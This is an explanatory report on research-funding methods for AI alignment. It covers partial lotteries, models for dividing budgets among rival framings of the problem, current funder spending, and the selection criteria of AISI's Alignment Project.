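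The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small grants since 2022 by drawing lots among the applicants who pass a screen, about 60% of the total. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, compared the small grants with the academy's fellowship schemes and estimated that the change added about 500 applicants a year.

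Before the change, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. Afterwards, they submitted 19% and won 17%. The gap stayed at two percentage points, so most of the gain in awards seems to come from who applied, and little from how the academy chose among applicants.

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme offers some evidence on what kind of research a draw favours. Reviewers assess anonymous proposals for risky projects, and the fund draws lots among those they consider fundable. *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the fund's ordinary grants. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* reports that success depended less on applicants' past citations and more on how novel and interdisciplinary their publications were. Citations to the resulting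 work also varied more, and about a quarter of the grant holders said their projects had missed their original objectives.

This can't be attributed to the draw alone, because the programme also hides applicants' names, asks for unusual ideas and gives small grants, and any of these could weaken the link with past citations. The draw is also random with respect to novelty, so it can have helped novel work only by replacing a ranking that would have counted against such work.

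### Drawing only where the ranking is uncertain

The Swiss method limits the draw to proposals that reviewers' scores can't clearly separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, use a model like Cortes and Lawrence's to separate each proposal's true quality from reviewers' strictness and error. From this they estimate the probability that any one proposal is better than any other, and then each proposal's expected rank:

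expected rank = 1 + the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

Suppose a funder can afford two of three proposals. The model gives proposal A a 90% chance of being better than B and a 95% chance of being better than C, and it gives B a 60% chance of being better than C. The expected ranks are:

A: 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.15

B: 1 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.30

C: 1 + 0.95 + 0.60 = 2.55

B is the last proposal the funder can afford, so the provisional funding line is 2.30. For each proposal, the funder then works out a range that has about a 50% chance of containing its true rank. A's range is well ahead of the line, so A gets a grant. If the ranges for B and C both run from 2 to 3, they include the line, and the funder draws lots between B and C for the second grant.

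Heyard and colleagues applied this method to five fellowship panels from February 2020. Only two panels needed a draw, and in each the draw chose two of four proposals to fund. A range with a probability higher than 50% would have been wider and put more proposals into the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure "a political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial.

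The model also assumes each proposal has a single true quality. If three reviewers score a proposal low because it doesn't fit a framing they share, their scores count as three pieces of evidence that the proposal is poor. The simple version that Heyard and colleagues recommend assumes the same spread of scores for every proposal, so a sharp split over one proposal doesn't make its estimated quality any less certain.

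### Allowing for a model that may be wrong

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder that fully trusts its statistical model gains nothing on average by drawing lots rather than making a fixed choice based on the model. A draw makes more sense for a funder that doesn't trust any model of its reviewers.

The MERIT method needs only a range of plausible quality for each proposal, such as the range from its lowest score to its highest. If two proposals' ranges overlap, MERIT treats either one as possibly the better. It then sets each proposal's chance of a grant to maximize the number of the best proposals the funder can expect to pick in the worst case.

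For example, suppose there is one grant and two proposals with overlapping ranges. If the funder picks one, it may always be picking the worse one. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever that is.

MERIT also never rejects a proposal whose whole range lies above that of a funded one. A draw like New Zealand's can, because every proposal that passes the screen has the same chance. In simulations based on the kind of model the Swiss foundation uses, MERIT picked about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss method. In the worst cases that Goldberg and colleagues considered, it picked as many as 19 percentage points more of them.

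Under both the Swiss method and MERIT, a larger budget can lower a proposal's chance of being funded. Using real Swiss data, Goldberg and colleagues found that raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss method, apparently because more proposals entered the draw.

A year later, the same researchers found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) that both methods can depend heavily on a single score. They looked for the one-point change in one review that would most alter applicants' chances. With data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, such a change could move one candidate's chance by 0.31 to 0.47 under MERIT and by 0.53 to 0.92 under the Swiss rule.

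These are worst cases from simulations in which 10% of candidates won. Goldberg and colleagues also built the ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time, while the Swiss foundation gets its ranges from its statistical model. Even so, a jump of more than 0.3 brings back the arbitrariness that funders use draws to avoid. The jump happens because a small change in score can move a proposal from certain rejection into the draw, or from the draw to guaranteed funding.

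Under their alternative, a proposal's chance of a grant rises linearly with its mean score, from 0% at a lower limit to 100% at an upper limit. The funder sets the slope, and the limits follow from the number of grants. Suppose four proposals have means of 4, 6, 8 and 9, there are two grants, and each point on the mean adds 25 percentage points. The chances are then 0%, 25%, 75% and 100%, which add up to two grants. If one of the second proposal's four reviewers raises their score by a point, its mean rises to 6.25 and its chance to about 29%. The chances of the two stronger proposals fall by about 2 percentage points each. A gentler slope reduces the effect of any single score but gives more grants to lower-scoring proposals.

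### What a draw saves and what it loses

Supporters of lotteries argue that funding already depends on luck, including which reviewers a proposal gets. Heyard and colleagues quote Fang and Casadevall, who called the current system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". With an open draw, applicants learn when reviewers couldn't separate their proposal from others, and panels don't have to argue over tiny differences.

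A lottery also helps a funder learn from its decisions. Applicants who win and lose the same draw differ only by chance, so comparing their later work gives a fair estimate of what the grants achieved. The studies of reviewer disagreement showed that such comparisons are hard when panels choose every winner. But New Zealand's 56 winners and 30 losers are too few to reveal rare successes, and some losers will have found money elsewhere.

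A lottery may also reduce wasted effort. In a contest, an extra week spent polishing a proposal mostly helps one applicant displace another. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, calculate that the effort wasted on proposals may be comparable to the scientific value of the research funded. If a good proposal only has to pass a screen to enter the lottery, applicants have less reason to keep polishing it.

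Whether a lottery saves applicants time seems to depend on when the draw takes place. In New Zealand, applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the draw. Of the 126 who answered a survey, 75% said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their application, and only 16% said they spent less.

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education instead holds its draw before the review. In 2024, it received 6,033 short project descriptions and randomly selected 500 applicants to write full proposals. Of the 461 who did, 152 won grants. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate that this process cost €4.2 million in people's time, 68% less than reviewing full proposals from everyone willing to write one. The estimate relies on applicants' own reports of their hours and of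 whether they would have applied without the lottery. The winners of the draw still face an ordinary review panel, so this design doesn't help proposals whose framing the panel dislikes.

The argument for lotteries most relevant to disagreement about what the problem is is that a draw protects unusual work. The philosopher Shahar Avin argued in *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015) that peer review favours the familiar, and that randomness can correct for this because the value of a line of research changes over time. In *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018), he noted that the early schemes in New Zealand and Germany all aimed to encourage novel ideas.

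Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, replies that reviewers can reject unorthodox proposals at the screening stage, where they have little time and need not explain their decisions. He cites a study of the European Research Council that found a penalty for risky proposals and traced it partly to the first stage of review. He would abolish proposals, give most research money directly to universities and distribute the rest by full lottery. This would remove the reviewers' bias, but reviewers could no longer screen out hopeless projects. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, points out that a full lottery also gives applicants no feedback.

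Partial lotteries also discard information. One New Zealand applicant asked, "Why not just use the rank?" That is a fair question if the ranking is informative. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, choosing by the panel's mean score beat a lottery, although that lottery included every rejected paper, not just those that had passed a screen.

Applicants' opinions of lotteries are mixed.

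| Who answered | What they judged | For the draw | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand applicants (Liu and colleagues) | A draw for Explorer Grants | 63% | 25% |
| New Zealand applicants (Liu and colleagues) | A draw for other kinds of grant | 40% | 37% |
| German applicants (Luebber and colleagues) | A draw before review, compared with ordinary review | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| German reviewers (Luebber and colleagues) | A draw before review, compared with ordinary review | 52.1% | 47.9% |

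Only 39% of the New Zealand applicants responded, and winners were more likely to respond. Among those who knew their results, 78% of winners accepted the draw, compared with 44% of applicants rejected by panels. In Germany, only 35% thought the draw was fairer than ordinary review. Applicants seem to accept draws more readily after reviewers have removed the weak proposals. Wang cites a 2022 survey by Philipps in which scientists rejected pure lotteries but accepted draws after peer review.

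If every proposal in a draw has the same chance, applicants may also have less reason to develop their proposals beyond what the screen requires, even when the idea is outstanding. Funding a few proposals directly, as the Volkswagen Foundation did, restores some of that incentive. A draw can also attract more applications, as it did at the British Academy, which adds to the work of screening.

### A draw among rival framings

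Most of the organisations that Goldberg and colleagues listed in 2026 as using partial lotteries are general science funders, and none specialises in alignment. An alignment funder that wanted to try a partial lottery would have to work out how its screening should treat proposals with rival framings of the problem.

Suppose a panel has three reviewers who hold framing X and one who holds framing Y. Each reviewer gives a competent proposal a 7 if it fits their framing and a 3 if it doesn't, and gives a weak proposal a 4 if it fits and a 2 if it doesn't. The funder receives 60 proposals from X and 20 from Y, and can afford ten grants. Half the proposals from each framing are competent.

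Competent X proposals have a panel mean of 6, and competent Y proposals have a mean of 4. If the screen requires a mean of 5, all 30 competent X proposals enter the draw, but no Y proposal does. The draw treats every proposal in it equally, but the panel's scores have already excluded framing Y.

| Design | Chance for a competent X proposal | Chance for a competent Y proposal | Expected grants to competent X, competent Y and weak proposals |
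|---|---|---|---|
| Full lottery | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.75, 1.25 and 5 |
| Panel mean of at least 5, then a draw | 33% | 0% | 10, 0 and 0 |
| Chance rises steadily above a panel mean of 3.5 | 31% | 6% | 9.4, 0.6 and 0 |
| Screen for competence within a framing, then one draw | 25% | 25% | 7.5, 2.5 and 0 |
| Screen for competence within a framing, then a separate draw for five grants in each | 17% | 50% | 5, 5 and 0 |

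If a proposal's chance of funding rises steadily with its panel mean, framing Y benefits only slightly, because the mean still depends on who is on the panel. MERIT would treat the two framings alike if it used the range from each proposal's lowest score to its highest, since competent proposals from both have scores from 3 to 7. But weak proposals have scores from 2 to 4, and because the ranges overlap, MERIT couldn't rule out that a weak proposal was among the best. It would therefore give all 80 proposals the same chance, as in a full lottery, and half of the grants would go to weak work.

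Screening proposals for competence within their own framing works better here. Specialists would answer only the second question from split scoring, whether the method would work if the problem were the right one. All 40 competent proposals would then enter a single draw. Framing Y proposals would receive an average of 2.5 grants, with about a 3.5% chance of receiving none.

This screen discards every judgement about importance, so a well-designed project that nearly all reviewers consider pointless would have the same chance as one they all consider vital. Supporters of a framing could also win it more grants by submitting more proposals or screening them leniently. If Y's specialists also passed Y's ten weak proposals, Y's expected number of grants would rise from 2.5 to 4.

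A draw stratified by framing removes that temptation. The funder sets the number of grants for each framing in advance and holds separate draws, so passing more Y proposals can't win more money for Y. This also guarantees Y some grants. But the funder still needs to use the competence screen rather than require a panel mean of 5, which would leave nobody in Y's draw.

Stratifying also has drawbacks. Somebody has to assign each proposal to a framing, which is difficult when many researchers hold parts of several. With five grants for each framing, a competent Y proposal has three times the chance of a competent X proposal, so some X applicants would present their work as Y. As in an unstratified lottery among competent proposals, a proposal that a reviewer considers dangerous would have the same chance as any other in its draw, so the funder would have to deal with such objections before the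 draw. The funder would also have to decide how many grants each framing should get, as it would with separate reviewer pools.

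## How should a budget be divided among rival views of the problem?

A funder that runs a separate draw or panel for each framing has to decide how much money each framing gets. In the portfolio method, the funder first divides its budget among several framings, then lets people who take each framing seriously choose the grants within its share. The tracks in the S-process work roughly this way, although recommenders can cross between them.

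### Why doubt alone doesn't justify spreading

Suppose a funder has £10 million and assigns credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three framings of the problem. For simplicity, assume that exactly one framing is correct, that money spent on a framing does good only if that framing is correct, and that success is worth the same under each framing.

A funder that gives three framings of the problem probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% should split its budget in those proportions only if returns diminish at a particular rate. Suppose instead that every pound spent on the correct framing does one unit of good, however much has already been spent, and that money spent on the others does none. A pound spent on the first framing then does 0.6 units of expected good, compared with 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on the third. The funder should give everything to the first framing, even though it thinks there's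 a 40% chance that the money will achieve nothing.

If returns diminish, the funder should move money between framings until the last pound does the same expected good in each one it funds. If good grows with the logarithm of spending, the last pound's expected return is the credence divided by the amount spent, so spending should be proportional to credence, which gives the 60/30/10 split. If good grows with the square root of spending, that return is the credence divided by twice the square root of the amount spent, so spending should be proportional to the square of the credence, in the ratio 36:9:1.

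For a rate between these two, the table uses an illustration from *Worldview Diversification*, in which Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, suggested that giving ten times as much to one cause might do only twice as much good.

| How good grows with spending | First framing (0.6) | Second framing (0.3) | Third framing (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | £10m | £0 | £0 |
| Square root (four times the money does twice the good) | £7.8m | £2.0m | £0.2m |
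| Ten times the money does twice the good | £6.9m | £2.6m | £0.5m |
| Logarithm | £6.0m | £3.0m | £1.0m |

The funder's doubts are the same in every row, so the case for splitting the budget depends on diminishing returns as well as doubt. To defend a 60/30/10 split, a funder needs evidence about how much the fifth million achieves compared with the first.

The logarithm also makes the first pound spent on each framing almost infinitely valuable, so every framing gets something, however implausible it is. A more realistic version uses the logarithm of one plus the spending in millions. Under this version, a funder with £10 million should divide it into £6.8 million, £2.9 million and £0.3 million, but a funder with only £1 million should give it all to the first framing. Small funders therefore have less reason to diversify than large ones.

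### How many people should work on the weaker idea?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked a similar question about dividing researchers' time in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. They all agree that the first is more likely to work, so each sensibly uses it. But only the second would have worked, so they never find the structure.

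In Kitcher's first model, *n* people using a method have a chance of success of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance with unlimited staff, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. If there are *N* people in all, the best number to put on the first method is:

n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose the first method has a *p* of 0.6, the second has 0.3, and *k* is 0.05. With ten people, the formula gives about 12 for the first method, so all ten should use it. With 20 people, 17 should use the first and 3 the second. With 40, 27 should use the first and 13 the second. Once enough people are using the first method, the next person adds more by joining the second.

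Kitcher's second model suits research that needs a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and then levels off. Researchers should divide between two methods if there are enough of them to staff both fully, but should all use the better method if there are too few to staff even one. The £0.2 million that the square-root rule gives the third framing might therefore pay for one or two isolated researchers who achieve very little. In that case, the funder should give that framing either much more or nothing.

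Dividing the budget may not require a central planner. Kitcher showed that scientists who only want a prize can divide themselves among methods quite well, because each has a better chance of winning with a less crowded method. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this idea to explain why science gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that this rule spreads effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that this argument relies on first findings being correct, but many fail to replicate.

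A more basic difficulty for alignment is that people can compete to solve a problem first only if they agree on what counts as solving it, and researchers with different framings don't. A mathematician who proves the FairBot bound gets no credit from people who think the bound is irrelevant. The incentives that might spread chemists across two methods would therefore do less to keep people working on an unpopular framing, so the funder must do more of the dividing itself.

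In his calculations, Kitcher also assumes that everyone has the same goal, agrees on each method's chances and can recognise the right answer. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed. His general definition is more useful here because it allows scientists to have different goals, and a funder can apply it without deciding whose goal is right. Under that definition, a community should reorganise its work when some other division would give every member a better chance of reaching their own goal.

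### Does variety help a field explore?

Kitcher's chemists know their options and the odds, but Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who have to discover which approaches are any good. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid stands for one approach to a topic, and its height shows how important that approach's findings would be. The grid is mostly flat, with two hills. Some scientists search independently, "followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them.

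Ten independent scientists found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, while ten followers never did. Mavericks did far better than either, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive.

However, *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found programming errors in two of the three strategies. On flat ground, for example, the independent scientists stood still 98% of the time. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill found both peaks about 24 times faster on average. Alexander and colleagues concluded that the benefit of variety depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists may have no way of knowing. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) also blamed implausible modelling choices for the result that mavericks alone do best, but in Thoma's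 own model a mixture of explorers and followers can help.

Kevin Zollman's models from 2007 and 2010 show how a field can drop a good idea too soon. Each scientist tests whichever theory currently looks best and sees some colleagues' results. A run of misleading results can persuade everyone to abandon the better theory, and then nobody collects the data that would show it is better. Groups that share fewer results, or whose members are stubborn, keep testing both theories for longer and more often end up with the right one. But if members are stubborn and share little, they may never agree. Zollman concluded that a field needs temporary diversity, lasting just long enough to test the alternatives. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) adds that sharing fewer results helps a lot only on difficult problems, and that it slows everyone down.

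A portfolio can give a minority framing time to develop without hiding anyone's results. Ending the diversity is harder. The scientists in Zollman's model all agree on what counts as a success, so evidence eventually leads them to the same view. If one group sees a new theorem as progress and another sees it as a curiosity, they might disagree as much after ten years of funding as they did at the start. The funder would have to say in advance which results would change its credences, as Dewey did when he assessed MIRI's work.

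Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* added a central funder to the landscape model. On large landscapes, funding that included some random allocation did significantly better than peer review. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape, so it would matter most in a field that researchers have barely explored. This is a reason to reserve part of an alignment budget for competent proposals that fit none of the funder's chosen framings, and perhaps to award that part by lottery.

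Both landscape models give each approach a single true importance that all scientists would agree on. A funder can use them to see how researchers miss good approaches to a problem they agree on, but not to decide how much to spend on people who think the problem is a different one.

### Budgeting without a shared scale

In the £10 million example, success was worth the same under every framing. If it were worth ten times as much under the third framing, that framing's weight would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for the others, and under logarithmic returns it would get about £5.3 million instead of £1 million. The funder therefore needs to compare the stakes as well as the odds, which is hard if one framing is about wrongful arrests and another is about human extinction.

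Open Philanthropy faced a broader version of this problem. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, noted that some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance, while others think they matter at least 1–10% as much as humans. These views lead to completely different grants. Open Philanthropy decided to support several worldviews, meaning broad sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. It didn't do this to reduce risk, since it said it aimed to be risk neutral. An investor diversifies partly to avoid bankruptcy, but a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers no special penalty.

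In a later revision, *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed placing money in "buckets", one for each worldview. A bucket's size would depend on the funder's credence in the worldview, the total value at stake according to it, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews.

Coefficient Giving's current policy, described in *Worldview Diversification*, covers four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving now thinks the best argument for diversifying is that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews, though it calls this philosophical claim controversial. It therefore divides money according to how credible each worldview seems overall, and says it has no precise formula. It accepts that the result won't be the best possible by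 any single standard.

A critic could answer that every budget implies a scale. If a funder could move £1 million from animals to global health and doesn't, it is acting as if the money does at least as much good where it is. A defender could reply that the split is a fair compromise between views and doesn't measure anything. But a compromise with fixed shares can still be wasteful. Suppose two worldviews each get £5 million a year for two years, and the best opportunities come this year by the first view's standards and next year by the second's. Both would do better if the first got £10 million this year and the second got £10 million next year, so the swap passes Kitcher's test, but fixed yearly shares rule it out.

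Most alignment research falls under one of the four worldviews, global catastrophic risk, so this policy doesn't divide money among alignment framings. Its main argument also fits some disputes between framings better than others. Agent foundations researchers and people who test models for hidden abilities often fear the same catastrophe but disagree about what would prevent it. Credences and a common measure of success suit that dispute. Disputes between these researchers and AI ethics researchers are partly about how to weigh present suffering against possible future suffering, and more evidence may not settle them. A funder could use judgement to divide its money between present and future harms, then use credences to divide the money within each part.

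### What others already pay for

Returns diminish as total spending in a field grows, including spending by other funders, so a funder needs to know where money already goes. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, gives estimates for each funder, many of which are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
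| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Including the smaller funders, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, though the bulletin counts some money twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 figure and over half of the 2026 one. Its staff's opinions therefore strongly affect which framings get money, however carefully the smaller funders divide theirs.

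These figures cover AI safety in general and don't separate research approaches. The closest published breakdown by approach is a set of staff estimates in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which adjusts a model by rewarding or correcting its output. Most of the AI industry funds this work. The estimate for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is 10 to 50 people, with funding from companies, foundations and government institutes.

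That is a gap of at least tenfold, but it is only a rough guide to spending, because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and salaries and computing costs vary widely. The teams that do iterative alignment also make commercial products, so some of their work would happen even if nobody worried about safety.

Spending by others can reverse a funder's priorities. In the earlier example, with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and logarithmic returns, others might already spend £20 million on the first framing, £1 million on the second and nothing on the third. The funder should then give £7.25 million to the second, £2.75 million to the third and nothing to the first, which it finds most plausible. The last pound given to either the second or the third still does more expected good than another pound would in the first. In 2016, Open Philanthropy similarly counted MIRI's shortage of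 other funders as a reason to support MIRI.

This works only if the £20 million buys research that people who hold the first framing would value. It can also go wrong if several funders reason this way without telling one another, since they could all fund the same neglected framing. They can avoid this by publishing their plans before they commit the money.

### Who sets the credences?

An average of a panel's opinions depends on whom the funder invites and which kind of average it uses. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Suppose a funder with £10 million used such a figure as its credence in a framing. If returns were logarithmic, that framing would get £1 million with the ordinary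 average and £150,000 with the geometric mean.

Modest changes in credence matter too, especially for framings the funder thinks unlikely. If the three credences were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the third framing's funding would double under logarithmic returns. Under square-root returns it would rise about fivefold, from £0.2 million to £1.1 million.

The people who choose grants within a framing shouldn't decide its share of the budget, since they'd have a reason to overstate their confidence in it. That leaves the decision with the funder or its donors. They can publish the probability they assign to each framing, with their reasons, and show how the split would change under other plausible probabilities. If a framing gets about the same amount under all of them, the funder can stop arguing about the exact probability.

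### How many framings are there?

A funder could count agent foundations as one framing, or as two if it separates work on decision-making from work on logical uncertainty. If the budget is divided equally among ten framings, each gets 10%. Counting one of them as two gives its supporters two shares out of eleven, or 18%. Supporters therefore have an incentive to get their framing counted as two, and they have the same incentive if every framing is guaranteed a minimum amount.

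Dividing the credence along with the framing removes this advantage. Suppose the funder splits the first framing, which has a credence of 0.6, into two parts with 0.3 each. Under logarithmic returns, each part gets £3 million, so the total remains £6 million. Under square-root returns, the total falls from £7.8 million to £6.4 million, so supporters would be better off claiming to be one group.

The square-root total falls because the formula treats the two parts as rivals, so that money spent on one is wasted if the other is correct. That may be false. The funder can test this by asking each group separately which of last year's proposals it would have funded. If the lists are nearly the same, the funder should treat the groups as one framing, even if they use different names.

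### Work that several framings want and work that some fear

Dividing a budget into separate shares can leave research that everyone finds useful underfunded, just as the S-process gave the sandbagging test nothing in the $60,000 example. The funder could consider such projects first and divide only the remaining money, or it could let the managers of the shares split a project's cost, as Habryka's platform does.

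Dividing a budget is harder when one side considers the other's work harmful. Suppose the supporters of two framings have £5 million each. By each side's standards, every pound it spends on its favourite research does 1 unit of good, and every pound the other side spends on its own favourites does half a unit of harm. If both fund their favourites, each side ends up with 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 million units of good. If both instead spent everything on neutral research that does 0.3 units of good per pound by both standards, each would end up with 3 million. Both sides would therefore prefer this arrangement, even though neither ranks the neutral research highly.

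The two sides may not both keep to the neutral research unaided, because if one does, the other can reach 6.5 units by going back to its favourites. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one the FairBot programs play, but here the funder can make the agreement binding by attaching conditions to each share. Without conditions, the managers of a separate share can also act alone on a dangerous project, which brings back the unilateralist's curse.

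### When time is short

The leaders of some large AI companies expect to automate AI research fully within a few years. Arb Research lists dates from mid-2027 to 2035. If the leaders are right, research that needs ten years may finish too late to help. Suppose the third framing needs ten years and the funder thinks there is a 30% chance of having that long. The framing's weight then falls from 0.1 to 0.03, and its share under logarithmic returns falls from £1 million to about £0.3 million. A small group also has less time to reach critical mass, and the funder has less time to learn from the results and change course.

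A deadline can also favour spreading the budget across framings. Hiring and training people takes time, so the tenth million spent on one framing in a single year may achieve much less than it would if the ten million were spent over five years. If so, returns diminish faster and the money should go to more framings. The funder should concentrate on work that can finish in time, but that work may come from several framings.

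Timelines are uncertain, and a funder that abandons a framing may find it hard to revive if AI takes longer than expected. The researchers will have found other jobs, and nobody will have trained replacements. Coefficient Giving cites this kind of flexibility as a practical reason to keep working across several worldviews. For a framing that depends on a handful of specialists, a few salaries might be enough to preserve the option of returning to it, even if the funder doubts that their current projects will finish in time.

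## How do funders settle the problem before review begins?

A funder can also choose between framings in its call for proposals, without dividing its budget. Most calls contain a remit, a list of priorities and the criteria reviewers will use. These criteria often include relevance, meaning how well a proposal serves the call's aims. Reviewers who score relevance judge a proposal against the funder's view of the problem, even if they disagree with that view.

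Suppose two reviewers who hold framing X give a proposal 10 and 9, and two who hold framing Y give it 2 and 3. The funder then rewrites its call to describe the problem in X's terms, and asks reviewers to score relevance to the call. The Y reviewers can now honestly give the proposal a 9, because it addresses the problem the call describes. The disagreement disappears from the scores, although nobody has changed their mind. If the call had described the problem in Y's terms instead, staff might have rejected the proposal before anyone scored it.

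Relevance affects decisions most when a funder sets a minimum score for it. Suppose reviewers score five criteria, including relevance, from 1 to 10. A proposal with a 2 for relevance and 9s for the rest averages 7.6, which beats a proposal with five 7s. But if the funder requires at least a 5 for relevance, the first proposal fails regardless of its other scores.

### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets two priority questions. One is how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", even when they attempt to. The other is how to design systems that don't attempt them.

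Researchers who work on the first question, often called AI control, assume that a system might turn against its users and look for ways to restrain it. Those who work on the second try to make restraint unnecessary. Both groups fit the remit, even if they disagree about which approach is more promising. Someone mainly concerned with wrongful arrests caused by facial-recognition errors fits it much less well, because the system in that case isn't attempting anything.

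Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem. The guidance suggested that they explain why the problem was "important and relevant to our Research Priorities". AISI then assessed each one on five criteria:

| Criterion | What AISI looked for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Research that serves the project's objectives, and preferably its listed priorities |
| Feasibility | Clear aims and a realistic method, timetable and budget |
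| Innovation | New approaches to developing or deploying AI safely |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs in line with the priorities, and a route to practical use |
| Team and resources | Suitable expertise and a justified budget |

Relevance is the first criterion. It is both scored and required, since under the guidance research "must align" with the project's objectives. The priorities come up again under actionability, so a proposal that doesn't fit them could lose marks twice. Actionability may be especially hard for theorists, since a mathematician who proves a bound may not know which company or regulator would use it. The guidance doesn't give the weight each criterion carried.

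According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At least 94% of the rejections therefore came at the first stage, for which the original timetable allowed one week. AISI did not report how many applications failed on relevance and how many on the other criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much of this selection depended on framing.

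Each shortlisted applicant then worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped them improve the full proposal. AISI says its team helped applicants sharpen their plan, their budget and their "theory of change", the chain of steps from the research to its intended effect. This help could prevent the kind of confusion Open Philanthropy's advisors had about the purpose of MIRI's papers. It could also benefit newcomers who have a useful method but don't know the alignment literature. However, applicants have a strong reason to accept a sponsor's suggestions, so proposals may move towards the sponsor's framing before the final reviewers see them.

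A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals, which stopped sponsors from assessing proposals they had helped to write. AISI describes this stage as assessment by expert reviewers and a moderation board. A moderation board can look for inconsistencies between reviewers, but there is little evidence about how well such boards work, and an independent report for UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, lists moderation panels among the practices that researchers have seldom studied.

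The most unusual rule is that each funder in the coalition may review and score applications by its own criteria. In principle, a funder with a different view of alignment could back work that the others rate poorly. But the rule applies only to full applications, so it doesn't help proposals that AISI rejected at the first stage. Funders' criteria may also differ for reasons unrelated to their views of alignment. For example, the Canadian AI Safety Institute reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research, according to CIFAR (2025), the Canadian research organisation that handles the money. The guidance does not list the other funders' criteria.

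The 60 projects come from fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, are studying how rules, incentives and access to information could shape the behaviour of AI systems. The physicist Eva Silverstein and her colleague Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that checks its own hypotheses and has as little agency as possible.

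This wide range of disciplines does not necessarily bring a wide range of framings. AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by discipline so that specialists can find work that suits them, and it welcomes ideas that aren't on the list, but every project has to address one of the same two questions. For a funder's purposes, an economist and a mathematician who both want to stop AI systems from escaping control may have more in common than two computer scientists who disagree about whether that could happen.

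Advisers also influence a funder's remit. AISI says its expert advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Two of the seven it lists, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment. Others come from psychology or AI control research, so the group doesn't share a single method. Bengio is also an adviser. The advisers help set the questions, though AISI's account of the selection process describes no role for them in choosing grants.

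By the time AISI announced the winners, new partners had brought the available funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI promised that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. This did not happen. By August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round criteria to compare with the first. (The same page says that the first round awarded over £27 million, which is slightly different from having £27 million available.)

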